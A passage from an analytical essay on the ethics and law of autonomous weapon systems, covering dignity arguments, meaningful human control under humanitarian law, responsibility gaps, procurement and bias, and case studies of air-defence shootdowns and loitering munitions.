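Sparrow also discusses a claim by Brian Williams that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which were far more destructive. Defenders of AWS could expect civilians to have a similar preference for AWS. Sparrow answers that people who must choose between two threats to their lives haven't freely consented to either. That is true, but their preference still shows which threat they fear more, and respect for them would be an odd reason to disregard it.

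Rosert and Sauer answer the remark that "when you are dead, you are dead" by arguing that it matters to the dying person whether anyone meant the death, and matters even more to the society that caused it. They fear that this society may lose touch with humanitarian norms if no soldier carries the burden of having killed. Renic and Schwarz similarly argue in *Crimes of Dispassion* that autonomous violence dehumanises those who inflict it as well as those who suffer it. These are serious harms, but they would probably not outweigh a large and well-established reduction in civilian deaths. The dignity argument is more persuasive when the reduction is small or unproven, or when only combatants would die either way.

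### Rosert and Sauer's advice to campaigners

Rosert and Sauer, who work at universities in Hamburg and Munich and support a ban on AWS, ask which argument campaigners should lead with. The campaigns against anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions won treaties in 1997 and 2008 by showing that these weapons can't tell a soldier from a civilian. Opponents of AWS adopted the same argument. Rosert and Sauer agree that current machines can't make this distinction, but they see two problems with leading with it.

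Better technology might remove the objection, as opponents of a ban already argue, and campaigners then have to argue about machines that don't exist. The message also implies that AWS are acceptable if they kill only combatants. States could respond by confining the weapons to places with few civilians, such as the high seas, instead of prohibiting them. Rosert and Sauer therefore want campaigners to begin with dignity, because combatants have it too and better sensors can't restore it. They add that the public's reaction is more visceral than legal, and cite polls in which 55 per cent of Americans opposed AWS and 71 per cent of Germans opposed handing control of weapons in war to AI.

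Their point about technology is sound. Sharkey prefers to base the case on what machines can't do, and sees no good reason to expect that they will learn what is morally acceptable, but that case has to be checked again with every new generation of machines. The dignity argument lasts longer partly because no test result could count against it, but for the same reason it may not persuade anyone who rejects its first premise. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two opponents of a ban whom Asaro quotes, complain that the discussion stops at a principle "that one either accepts or does not". Asaro answers that the principle is already implicit in the law of war, which makes the argument a legal one again, as Rosert and Sauer hoped to avoid.

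Campaigners do not appear to have followed the advice. When Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots appealed to states before the November review conference in Geneva, they listed unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks, algorithmic bias and weaker accountability. Dignity appeared only in the closing quotation. The dignity argument may have had more influence on what campaigners ask for than on the reasons they give. In *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini note that the campaign moved from demanding a ban to demanding meaningful human control, and that moral arguments of this kind support especially strict forms of such control.

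### Targeting people and targeting objects

The argument leads most directly to a ban on AWS that target people. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed such a ban since 2021, along with restrictions on other AWS. Its ethical reason is close to the argument above, and its legal reason is to protect civilians and fighters who are out of action. Stop Killer Robots also wants to prohibit systems that target people, according to the news outlet Anews. The review conference, however, agreed only to two more years of talks.

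The legal reason is that a person's status can change quickly. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) explains that civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and that a soldier gains protection once he is wounded and defenceless or clearly shows that he wants to surrender. A target profile made up of body heat and the shape of a rifle does not reflect any of these changes. Sparrow gives the example of a badly wounded soldier, alone and unable to signal, whom a robot could hardly tell from one lying in ambush.

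An incoming missile has nobody aboard, so shooting it down raises no question of recognition. Asaro therefore allows that a treaty might exempt missile defences and reactive armour, which explodes outwards to protect a vehicle from a projectile. But a tank has a crew. If the first premise is true, an AWS that destroys the tank without anyone having considered the crew wrongs them as it would wrong a soldier on foot. The ICRC's line between people and objects is easier to defend on legal and practical grounds, since a tank is almost always a military object and is easier to identify than a combatant. But Sparrow points out that a warship too badly damaged to fight may look the same on radar as one that is still a threat.

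The proposed ban leaves out decision support systems (AI-DSS), although the first premise applies to their users too. Asaro warned in 2012 that a poorly trained person who has to approve a stream of targets on a screen might be "no better than an automaton".

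## The view that human control is what law and responsibility require

Asaro worries about what an operator who approves a stream of targets knows and what she can still change. Many lawyers and policy researchers start from the same concern, and their argument doesn't depend on the claim that death by machine is undignified. Researchers at SIPRI have developed this position furthest, often with the ICRC, and iPRAW published a report on human control in 2019.

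1. International humanitarian law (IHL) binds states and people, not machines.
2. To obey it, an attacker must be able to foresee roughly what her weapon will do, and to limit its effects.
3. The user of an autonomous weapon system (AWS) gives up some of this foresight.
4. So she may use one only where other measures restore enough of it.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, which the states in the Geneva talks wrote into their 2019 report. The second follows from the ban on indiscriminate attacks, which covers any weapon whose effects the attacker can't limit as the law requires. The ICRC (2021) supports the third by pointing out that the user of an AWS doesn't choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. Most of the disagreement is about the conclusion and about how much foresight is "enough".

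This argument covers more weapons than the dignity argument, because a machine that targets empty lorries can also hit a school bus. But if a user can foresee the effects of an AWS well enough, the argument gives her no reason not to use it.

### What the user no longer knows

SIPRI and the ICRC held a workshop in Stockholm in June 2019. The resulting report, *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), describes three difficulties for someone who wants to use an AWS lawfully.

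The first difficulty is that the legal test of proportionality requires value judgements, which are hard for engineers to build into a weapon that works with measurements. A commander may consult a statistical estimate of civilian harm, but many experts agree that it can't replace her decision about whether that harm is excessive.

Whether something is a lawful target can also change. A bridge is one only while its destruction offers a definite military advantage, and a house stops being one when the enemy soldiers leave it. Engineers write the target profile long before the attack, so some of the assumptions behind a strike are older than the user's own.

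Finally, the effects are hard to predict, even for a weapon that follows a fixed rule, because they depend on what passes in front of its sensors. The effects of a weapon that continues to learn after activation are even harder to predict, since the rule may also change.

How serious these difficulties are depends partly on when an attack begins. Some lawyers say it begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. Boulanin and colleagues say it begins when the user activates the weapon, because from then on the weapon endangers everyone in the area who fits its profile. They take this view from an older discussion of landmines, in which military lawyers felt that an attack occurs whenever a mine directly endangers a person. On this reading, a weapon that searches for eight hours is attacking the whole time, and the user has to be able to justify all of it.

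### Three kinds of control

The report groups the possible remedies into limits on the weapon, limits on the environment, and interaction between the weapon and the people using it.

Limits on the weapon restrict what it may attack, where, for how long and with how large a warhead. Engineers can add a list of hospitals and schools that it must not strike, or a mechanism that makes it return or destroy itself if it leaves its assigned area. Such limits may be nearly enough when the target is military by nature, like a warship or an incoming missile. They can't be enough for a bridge, because its status as a military target depends on how people are using it that day.

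Limits on the environment keep civilians away from the weapon. A force can declare and enforce an exclusion zone at sea or in the air, and put up fences and warning signs on land. Armed forces already do this with sea mines, anti-vehicle mines and automatic air defences, but such limits are of little use in a town where people have to go out for water.

Human–machine interaction means that someone watches the weapon and can stop it. This requires a working radio link, a clear picture of the target area and enough time. The report borrows a scale of human involvement from Daniele Amoroso and colleagues. At one end, a person deliberates about every target before attacking it. Further along, she picks from a list drawn up by software or approves a target it has selected. At the far end, she can only veto. If she approves a list or a proposal without scrutinising it, Boulanin and colleagues also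 count the system as an autonomous weapon system in effect, so their argument applies to decision support too.

Proper supervision takes a lot of people. The report cites Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke's formula for how many people it takes to run robots safely: one per vehicle, one per payload, and one safety officer. A single drone with a single payload needs three people. A swarm of fifty such drones would need 101, which would defeat much of the purpose of having a swarm. The formula is only a rough guide, but it shows how many people a promise of human supervision can require.

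Boulanin and colleagues expect that nearly every attack will need all three kinds of control, in varying proportions. If the enemy jams the radio link, or missiles arrive faster than anyone can react, supervision fails and the limits on the weapon and the environment have to be tighter. For weapons that target people, they think these limits are unlikely ever to be enough, because a soldier can surrender at any moment. Someone would always have to supervise the weapon and might have to control it remotely, in which case it would no longer be an AWS. Their mainly legal argument brings them close to the ban on targeting people that the ICRC proposed a year later.

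Whatever the mixture, the user must have "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects where she uses it, and must exercise judgement and intent in the specific attack.

### A worked example

The following example is illustrative and its figures are invented. A commander sends a loitering munition to find military lorries. Its software sometimes mistakes a civilian vehicle for one of them. The number of false matches she should expect is

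expected false matches = A × (d + r × t) × p

where A is the search area in km², d is the number of civilian vehicles already there per km², r is the number that arrive per km² per hour, t is the length of the search in hours, and p is the chance that the software misclassifies a civilian vehicle. Suppose that d = 0.5, r = 1 and p = 0.02.

| Search | Calculation | Expected false matches |
|---|---|---|
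| 20 km² for one hour | 20 × (0.5 + 1) × 0.02 | 0.6 |
| 2 km² for ten minutes | 2 × (0.5 + 0.17) × 0.02 | about 0.03 |
| 20 km² for one hour, roads closed to new arrivals | 20 × 0.5 × 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 20 km² for one hour, software with half the error rate | 20 × (0.5 + 1) × 0.01 | 0.3 |
| 20 km² for one hour, with a supervisor who stops three false matches in four | 0.6 × 0.25 | 0.15 |

The first two searches use the same software, but the wide one produces more than twenty times as many false matches as the narrow one. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is about 45 per cent in the wide search and under 3 per cent in the narrow one. To make the wide search as safe as the narrow one through better software alone, engineers would have to cut the error rate from one in 50 to about one in 1,100. So knowing that a weapon is "98 per cent accurate" is very little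 help in judging whether a particular attack with it is lawful.

The comparison slightly overstates the advantage of the narrow search, because a munition that searches a tenth of the area will also find fewer military lorries. Ten narrow searches would cover the same 20 km² and produce about 0.27 false matches, which is less than half of 0.6 rather than a twentieth. The remaining gain comes from the shorter time. The formula leaves out a further practical gain, since a commander can look at 2 km² before she launches and choose a place where d is low.

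The formula simplifies a great deal. It assumes that the sensors examine every vehicle exactly once, but a munition that circles for an hour may scan the same bus many times, and each scan is another chance to misidentify it. It treats errors as independent, but software that mistakes one white van for a military lorry will probably mistake the next one too. It counts matches rather than strikes, although a munition with one warhead can strike only once. It leaves out bystanders near a real target and enemies who deliberately confuse the sensors. Above all, no commander in a war knows d, r and p this well. Even a correct figure would not settle whether the attack is proportionate, which also depends on the military advantage.

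### Who answers for a false match

Suppose the munition in the narrow search strikes a bus. The commander chose a quiet area, kept the search short and had good reason to trust the software. The engineers tested it properly and disclosed the error rate. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap if nobody can fairly be blamed because nobody intended the harm or could have foreseen it.

Sparrow applied this idea to weapons in a 2007 article. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered, and asked whom we could hold responsible. If the programmers warned that the machine might choose badly, it seems unfair to blame them for its choice. The commander gave the order, but the more the machine chooses for itself, the less her order determines what it does. Nobody can punish the machine, because it can't suffer. Sparrow compared using the weapon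 to using child soldiers, who act for themselves but whom we can't hold fully responsible. He concluded that using such a weapon would be wrong, because fighting justly requires someone to be answerable for the deaths.

The argument applies only to machines with a good deal of independence. If a commander fires a sensor-fused munition at a street full of buses, there is no responsibility gap, because she could easily have foreseen the result. A gap becomes more likely as the weapon searches for longer and its software becomes harder to understand.

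Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers then working at Delft, proposed in 2018 to close the gap by defining meaningful human control more precisely. They adapted a theory of free will and set two conditions for such control.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter for those reasons. If a commander wants to destroy ammunition lorries and spare civilians, a munition that holds off when a bus pulls up beside a lorry tracks both reasons. A munition that dives on any warm engine responds poorly to both.

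The tracing condition requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for the outcome. This condition can fail even if everybody is competent, because the necessary knowledge may be split between people. For example, an engineer may know that the software confuses buses with lorries but not where the army will use it, while the commander knows that buses use the road but has never heard of the fault.

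On this account, a weapon could be under meaningful control while no one is watching it. But the tracking condition is hard to apply because the people involved often have different reasons. If the government wants few civilian deaths and the brigade wants the depot destroyed by morning, it isn't obvious whose reasons the weapon should track.

Command responsibility covers only part of the responsibility gap, although some lawyers argue that it already closes it. A commander is liable for her subordinates' crimes if she knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine therefore requires a subordinate who commits a crime, which a munition can't do. It can reach a general who lets his officers use AWS recklessly, but not an officer who launches one carefully and causes harm through bad luck. Ordinary criminal law won't reach her either, since war crimes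 usually require intent or knowledge. SIPRI's *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) therefore considers state responsibility alongside individual criminal responsibility. A state can owe reparations for a violation even if no soldier is guilty of a crime. SIPRI also observes that everybody in the policy debate agreed that someone must be held responsible, but the debate had paid little attention to how this would be done in practice.

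Others reply that such gaps are common in war. Shells fall short and informants make honest mistakes, and nobody proposes to ban artillery because no one can be blamed for some of the deaths it causes. This reply seems right about the careful commander in the narrow search but less convincing about the wide search, where she could have known that a false match was nearly as likely as not. If she launches anyway, she is responsible for taking that risk, even if she could not have foreseen which vehicle the munition would hit. The responsibility gap is therefore a weak reason to ban every AWS but quite a good reason to demand control measures, because a person who sets the area, time and target type makes choices that others can question afterwards.

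### Whether the law contains a duty of control

No article of international humanitarian law explicitly requires a person to control a weapon. A critic can accept the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution but deny that they together create a separate duty to keep human control.

Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023), in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, set out to establish how far states agree. They divide the question into what international humanitarian law permits, prohibits and requires, and draw on proposals from the Geneva talks and a workshop with 27 legal experts. The British foreign ministry paid for the project, and Britain is one of the states that disagree.

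States seem to agree that IHL permits people to rely on autonomous functions, but only to a limited extent. The experts gave four reasons for a limit. First, some rules explicitly address people, such as the rule that "those who plan or decide" on an attack must take precautions. Second, machines can't be accountable. Third, some rules call for judgements that nobody can turn into technical indicators. Fourth, unlimited reliance might violate the Martens Clause, which protects people under "the principles of humanity" where no treaty covers the case. The last reason reintroduces the dignity argument, and not all states accept it.

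The rule on doubt illustrates the third reason. An attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian must presume that the person is one. Engineers could program a munition not to strike when its confidence score falls below a set level. Most or all of the experts thought this would be a useful extra safeguard but should not replace a person's own doubt. A confidence score reflects how well an image matches the training data, and software can give a high score to something that was absent from that data.

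The disagreement about what IHL prohibits could matter more in practice. An attack must aim at a "specific military objective". Some say this can be a class of targets, such as any enemy tank in a valley. Others say that with an AWS it has to be one particular target. On the second reading, a munition that searches for tanks and attacks any it finds is unlawful however accurate it is, and most of the weapons in this debate would be unlawful too.

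The United States and Britain hold that IHL allows users to rely heavily on autonomy as long as the decisions reflect human agency and people remain accountable. In their view, a person can make the necessary judgement well in advance if the technology and circumstances allow. Some states add that this person does not necessarily have to stay in control from activation until the weapon releases its payload. Other states answer that such judgements become outdated and must be made reasonably close in time to the attack.

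The duty to call off an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military one is a useful test of these positions. A state that wants freedom of action can argue that nothing becomes apparent to a user who has no radio link, so she breaks no rule. This would make ignorance a way to comply, and it fits badly with the duty to do everything feasible to verify the target. But the opposite reading, that a user must always be able to call off an attack, needs qualification, because artillery is lawful and nobody can recall a shell. The sensible position is probably between the two. A gunner's assumptions have to hold for less than a minute or so at a place she has chosen, while an AWS user's may have to hold for hours over a whole district. The longer the assumptions have to hold, the more the user needs some way to check them.

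The critics therefore seem to be right that IHL contains no free-standing duty of control, but its other duties still require a good deal of control in most real settings. Boulanin and colleagues found that the two camps at their workshop could agree on all three kinds of measure, at least as a minimum. One camp thinks the measures respond to the limits of today's technology, which engineers may overcome, while the other thinks the law will always require them. This disagreement matters little now but could matter a lot later, which is one reason states still argue over whether to write a duty of control into a treaty.

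### Whether "reasonable certainty" is too vague

The SIPRI–ICRC report doesn't specify whether a commander who needs "reasonable certainty" can accept, for example, a 3 per cent chance of hitting a bus. It says that trying to specify the criteria for control in technical detail might even be counterproductive. Researchers at PRIO have also examined how vague "control" is.

Supporters of the standard partly concede that it is vague. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), writing for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, say the phrase "meaningful human control" has a "constructive ambiguity" that helps states talk to one another, but they treat it as a placeholder that still needs more precise content. This ambiguity may not help a lieutenant, and it lets a state endorse the phrase without changing anything it does.

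In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues try to supply a threshold for a ban the ICRC recommends on weapons whose effects users can't "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain. They argue that the ban needs a threshold because predictability is a matter of degree. The threshold should not depend on predictability alone, they add, because a very unpredictable weapon that can do almost no damage may be acceptable.

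Their method comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Analysts look at the hazard (for example the payload, the range and the ability to learn), who and what is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are, and the measures available in response. They then estimate how likely and severe the harm is and compare that with the risk the community will tolerate. In the worked example, p is part of the hazard, d and r are part of the exposure, and a time limit is part of the response.

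The method is useful because it makes a hidden judgement visible, but it doesn't make that judgement any easier. Blanchard and colleagues admit that it is hard to say who the community is at the international level, and they leave the thresholds to a forum with many participants. A country that launches munitions and the villagers beneath them will tolerate very different risks, and the villagers are less likely to be represented in the forum.

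SIPRI's own answer is to work through cases. Its report *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2021) noted that the limits in existing law were partly disputed and partly underexplored. Two years later, Bruun and colleagues concluded that so much depends on context that states should test the rules against concrete scenarios. *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bruun 2024) used scenarios to look for limits under a scheme that would prohibit some AWS and restrict the rest. UNIDIR has since taken up the idea, and *Navigating International Humanitarian Law in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* (Puscas 2026) presents its compendium of realistic scenarios.

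Lawyers usually clarify a vague standard by applying it to particular cases. Courts have decided so many road accident cases, for example, that drivers know roughly what "reasonable care" means, even without a formula. Scenarios are a weaker substitute because no judge decides them and states can interpret the same one differently. But if states agreed on a few dozen, an officer could at least compare her own plan with them.

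### Bias, and the people who buy the software

A commander can shorten a search, but she can't determine p herself. She depends on measurements made before the army bought the munition, and an average may mislead her.

SIPRI's 2025 comparison of autonomous weapons and decision support lists bias among the known limitations of AI, with effects that differ by gender and race. In the worked example, bias would make p vary with the type of vehicle. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the software misclassifies 1 per cent of the vehicles common in its training data and 6 per cent of the others, such as farm lorries of a make that its developers rarely saw. If the test set contains four of the common kind for every one of the others, the measured error rate will be 2 per cent. In a district where everybody drives the farm lorries, the wide search will produce 1.8 false matches instead of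 the 0.6 expected from the test. Bias can therefore become a legal problem as well as a question of fairness, because the commander believes that she can foresee the effects of her weapon but underestimates the false matches by a factor of three.

Goussac and Boulanin find a promise to reduce bias in nearly every set of principles for military AI, though the documents don't specify which kinds of bias. The promise is difficult to keep because the software is opaque, the datasets are large, and no buyer can test a system everywhere soldiers might use it. Goussac and Boulanin argue that armed forces should nevertheless turn such promises into obligations when they buy. Before a tender, officials can still specify an acceptable error rate, a test protocol and a way for the operator to intervene, all of which may be difficult to add later. The contract then determines what the supplier must prove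 and who is liable for a failure.

The legal duty to review new weapons also applies at this stage. But the 1977 protocol doesn't define "new", and software changes often. If a supplier retrains the munition's software after the review, p may change for every later attack, and lawyers may disagree about whether another review is required. Goussac and Boulanin suggest that contracts should require suppliers to share the documents needed for repeated reviews.

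Faster buying makes this harder. Under a model that Britain adopted in 2024, digital programmes should take no more than three years, and the forces receive a minimal version early and improve it in use. The model includes expert checks at the start of a programme, but according to Goussac and Boulanin it doesn't specify how the ministry's promises about responsible AI apply to purchasing. In Ukraine, units can buy directly from an online catalogue of more than 1,000 products. The products reportedly have to pass a legal and ethical review first, but few details of that review are public.

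Early versions need not be bad for control. If a force starts with a small area and a short search, and records every false match, it will learn more about p than it could from a brochure. To do this, it needs its own engineers or an independent tester, and access to information that suppliers often treat as a commercial secret.

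## The view that control is already being lost in practice

Ingvild Bode, Hendrik Huelss and their colleagues in Odense argue that armed forces have for decades been deciding how much control people should have over weapons, without debating it, through the way they design and operate weapons and train crews. In their view, this has produced a weak form of control that now seems normal. An operator at a console can refuse to fire, but she often has too little time or knowledge to judge whether she should.

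If this view is right, a treaty that requires "meaningful human control" may change little, because states can interpret the phrase to fit what their crews already do.

### How practice makes a norm

In the AutoNorms sense, a norm is a shared understanding of what is appropriate. It can be unwritten and belong to a small group, such as the people who build and run air defences. Bode distinguishes "public-deliberative" norms, which diplomats create deliberately by arguing about a rule in public, from "practice-based" norms, which come from what people repeatedly do.

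The process might begin with engineers designing a display for an operator who has ten seconds to react, because the previous system allowed that long. Instructors would then teach crews to trust the software, since ten seconds leaves no time for anything else, and officials would write the requirements for the next weapon with such crews in mind. After a few rounds, everyone would act as if ten seconds were long enough to decide whether to kill someone, though nobody had argued that it was.

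Practice can also fill in the meaning of a written rule. Since 1987, an American law has forbidden ballistic missile defences to use lethal fire without an "affirmative human decision", a phrase that nobody has defined. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on the Patriot for many years, thinks the law has hardly affected how the army builds or runs these systems. In his account, the army can satisfy it with little more than "a warm body" at the control station. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) draws heavily on his work.

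Fully autonomous weapons are therefore not the main concern. An article on the website E-International Relations takes the same position, arguing that AI in weapons matters because human control "is increasingly becoming compromised in human-machine interactions".

### Twenty-eight air defence systems

Bode and Watts studied air defence because armed forces automated it early. In the Second World War, gunners tracked aircraft by hand, and the gunsight only corrected for the aircraft's movement. Supersonic aircraft and guided missiles then left crews much less time to respond. CNAS (2021), an American think tank, traces a similar history in SAGE, an American air-defence computer network. Operators at first ordered weapons to engage a target, but the network could later send updates to the "shooters" with nobody in between.

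Bode and Watts's catalogue covers 28 systems: 11 for close-in defence, 11 that defend a wider area, and six against ballistic missiles. They chose systems to cover all three types, the leading developers of autonomous weapons, and the period from the 1970s to the present. They also deliberately included systems that had shot down airliners and two that campaigners considered unproblematic.

Open sources rarely show what an operator does, so Bode and Watts recorded two indirect measures: how fast a system can react in automatic mode and how many targets it can handle at once. Five of the close-in systems reportedly take about six seconds from detection to firing. Russia's S-400 reportedly needs nine or ten seconds and can engage up to 36 targets at once. People involved in designing an Indian missile defence system say a person may be needed only to abort an interception.

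From this, Bode and Watts conclude that the operator's role is now "minimal" but also "impossibly complex". For most of a shift, the operator has almost nothing to do, which makes it hard to stay alert. Then she has a few seconds to judge a classification that she did not make, which in the Patriot's case comes from software with more than 3.5 million lines of code.

The catalogue is better evidence of what the systems can do than of how people use them, because Bode and Watts seldom know which mode a force uses or what its rules of engagement allow, and they call the entries indicative. Upgrades have also not always reduced the operator's role. The French Crotale gained an infrared camera that, according to its manufacturer, lets the operator see whether a dot on the radar is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone.

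### What real control would require

Bode and Watts set three conditions for meaningful control, and add that the operator must also be able to abort.

1. She understands how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses.
2. She understands the situation around her well enough to judge what the target might be.
3. She can scrutinise the system's choice instead of simply trusting it, for example by checking it against another source.

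Bode and Watts want states to write these conditions into international law as requirements that every weapon must meet. This is stricter than the scheme of Boulanin and colleagues, in which limits on the weapon and its surroundings can partly compensate for weak supervision. Bode and Watts consider the interaction between operator and machine decisive because that is where someone judges the particular target. Their evidence comes from cases in which people died despite limits on targets and area.

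### The Patriot in Iraq, 2003

In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, and on 2 April Patriots shot down a US Navy F-18. Three airmen died in total. Between the two incidents, an American F-16 pilot attacked a Patriot battery after its radar locked onto him. Bode and Watts reconstruct the loss of the Tornado mainly from a British accident summary and American reviews.

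1. Before the war, the US Army had grown so confident in the Patriot's automatic mode that it cut crews' training and experience.
2. The software sorted objects by how they flew. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, reflected the many types in use worldwide rather than the ones Iraq was known to have.
3. The software classified the Tornado as one of these missiles.
4. The system sent the aircraft a friend-or-foe query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically. No answer came.
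5. The crew had about a minute. The British defence ministry found that they had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.
6. The person who made the decision was a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training. The crew fired.

The army already knew that the software misclassified some tracks, but treated this as a technical fault it would soon fix and did not properly warn operators. The friend-or-foe system had also performed badly in training exercises. An American review board wrote that it was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

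The lieutenant could abort, so the system would have met a rule that merely required a person in the loop. But the crew didn't know the software's weaknesses and had no other evidence they could use to question it. A minute is several times longer than the reaction times in the catalogue, which suggests that more time would not have helped much without better information.

Automation was only part of the cause. The British inquiry also listed the condition of the Tornado's friend-or-foe equipment, the firing doctrine and "autonomous Patriot battery operation", which in air defence can simply mean that a battery is working apart from the wider network. But a later review at the Army Research Laboratory supports Bode and Watts on the main point. It found that the army had automated functions "without due regard for the consequences for human performance", and described a "blind faith in technology".

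### The airliner over Tehran, 2020

On 8 January 2020, two missiles from an Iranian Tor-M1 launcher destroyed Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 and killed all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at bases housing American troops in Iraq a few hours earlier, and its air defences were on their highest alert. According to General Amir Ali Hajizadeh of the Revolutionary Guards, crews had received several warnings of incoming cruise missiles.

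The Tor-M1 is a short-range, vehicle-mounted system, and crews often operate it without a connection to the national radar network. This crew apparently lacked a full picture of the air traffic over the city. The operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile and tried to ask his superiors for permission to fire, but couldn't reach them because of jamming or heavy network traffic. He had about ten seconds to decide, and he fired.

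Iranian officials blamed human error. Bode and Watts object that this places too little blame on designers and commanders, since operating such systems normally involves making quick decisions with little information. Their objection seems fair, because a crew that has ten seconds to identify an aircraft, without flight data or a working line to headquarters, will eventually misidentify one.

It is much less clear that automation caused the mistake. Bode and Watts don't know whether the launcher was in manual or automatic mode, but they think manual is more likely, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software would not have matched the two. If so, the operator misidentified the airliner himself, and more technology, such as a link to civilian flight data, might have saved it. Bode and Watts also rely largely on press reports and official statements from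 the days after the crash, so their account of the crew's actions is provisional.

### Loitering munitions

Unlike air defences, which mostly stay near what they protect, loitering munitions travel. In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts (2023) catalogued 24 loitering munitions that at least 16 states had acquired, and studied their use in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine.

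Manufacturers generally advertise loitering munitions as having a person in the loop. The munition may find and track a target, but the operator watches the video, authorises the strike, and on many models can call it off if civilians appear. Most therefore do not count as autonomous weapon systems (AWS). Israel's Harpy, an early model that searches for enemy radars, is the exception usually cited.

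But many of the weapons appear to have a "latent" ability to identify and attack targets without approval. A force might use it when the enemy jams the video link, because the operator can then no longer see the target. The evidence that any force has done so is suggestive at best. Bode and Watts cite a UN panel on Libya, which reported that Turkish Kargu-2 munitions may have been programmed to attack without a data connection to the operator. They also quote a Ukrainian officer who said in 2022 that his country already conducted "fully robotic operations".

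The operator's surroundings also matter. A soldier who carries a small munition in a backpack will use it close to the fighting, not calmly at a tidy screen as brochures show. She may check a suggested target less carefully there, or lack the awareness of her surroundings that a proper check requires. Of the 24 munitions, 14 have target profiles for people and 18 are advertised for use in towns. The anti-personnel and anti-armour models can stay in the air for between 15 minutes and six hours, long enough for the people below to leave and others to arrive.

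In a post on the ICRC's law blog, Bode and Watts say that loitering munitions set problematic precedents for human control. But they also urge states to "affirm, retain, and strengthen the current standard" of direct human assessment of each target, so they evidently think the standard still exists. Control over these weapons seems to be at risk rather than already lost, though Bode and Watts admit that open sources can't establish how good that control is in practice.

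### What accidents can prove

Bode and Watts examined five air defence failures, chosen partly for being the most prominent and best documented. Their sample, like any record of accidents, excludes uneventful shifts.

For the Patriot, we at least know the total number of engagements. The two shootdowns were 18 per cent of its 11 engagements in the 2003 campaign, a rate that the army called unacceptable. But if we treat the engagements as independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that rate is about 2 to 52 per cent. The total also excludes every friendly aircraft that crews tracked but did not shoot at, presumably a very large number.

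The destruction of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 allows a rare comparison between a ship with the new Aegis air defence system and one without it. The cruiser USS Vincennes, which had Aegis, mistook the airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. The frigate USS Sides, which was nearby without Aegis but had access to the same radar data, held its fire because the aircraft wasn't behaving like a fighter. The complex system may have made things worse, but so may stress, since the Vincennes was in the middle of a gun battle with Iranian boats. Too much trust in the machine does not explain the crew's belief that the airliner was descending, because the display showed it climbing.

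Bode and Watts answer, in effect, that accidents let them see how crews work, and that the problems they found match what psychologists have long known about people who supervise machines. This is a good defence of their account of how control fails, but they don't show that crews made fewer mistakes when they aimed by eye. Gunners in 1943 had more control in Bode and Watts's sense and could still shoot down friendly aircraft.

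### Whether air defence is a special case

Some missiles arrive within seconds, too fast for anyone to aim at them by hand, and a ship whose crew stops to deliberate carefully may sink. Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, concluded in 2020 that Israel's Iron Dome and the American Phalanx seemed to be under meaningful human control. It noted that they operate within tight limits, target munitions and allow a person to override them. Weak supervision might therefore be acceptable for air defence without implying anything about other weapons.

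Bode and Watts reply that such limits have failed. A system meant to target only missiles kills people when it mistakes an aircraft for one. They also call the demand for speed something of a self-fulfilling prophecy, because faster weapons create a need for faster defences. The study of loitering munitions shows that automated targeting has already spread to mobile weapons that can search for people in towns.

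The first reply is strong. The argument from loitering munitions is weaker, because it shows that two kinds of weapon share some technology, but not that designers or commanders copied the weaker standard of control from air defence. Some officials have explicitly treated defensive systems as an exception, and such an exception can last for a long time without becoming the rule. Lord Astor of Hever, answering a question for the British defence ministry in 2014, said that people acquired all targets except with a few defensive systems such as the Phalanx, and that a person had to authorise even those to fire.

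### Whether a habit is a norm

People often do things they don't think are right, so a common practice isn't necessarily an accepted norm. International lawyers have a similar problem with customary law, which requires both a general practice and a belief that the law demands it.

Armed forces seem to have responded to the accidents rather than simply accepting them. After the 2003 shootdowns, Patriot crews needed specific permission from the air force to fire, a restriction so tight that, in Hawley's account, it "took Patriot out of the fight". After the Vincennes incident, the US Navy spent seven years on research and redesigned parts of the Aegis display.

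Bode and Watts regard these reforms as tactical changes. The armed forces knew about the problems but kept adding automated functions and never reconsidered whether they should, so Bode and Watts infer that the militaries had tacitly accepted a smaller role for the operator. This reasoning makes the thesis very hard to disprove, because almost any behaviour would fit it if silence counts as acceptance and reforms count as only tactical.

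The evidence would be stronger if a state used its existing weapons as the standard for what a new rule may require. Bode and Watts's closest example is Britain's definition of an autonomous system, which required the system to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Critics called this threshold futuristic, and no weapon in the catalogue comes close to meeting it. A House of Lords committee complained that the definition hampered efforts to agree on an international one, and asked the government to align it with other countries' definitions. Such a definition keeps existing weapons out of the debate, much as the thesis predicts, though Britain may have had other reasons for choosing it.

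On this evidence, practice clearly affects what people think a rule about control can reasonably require. But the two catalogues and five accidents are not enough to show that states have accepted meaningless control as appropriate.

### From control to agency

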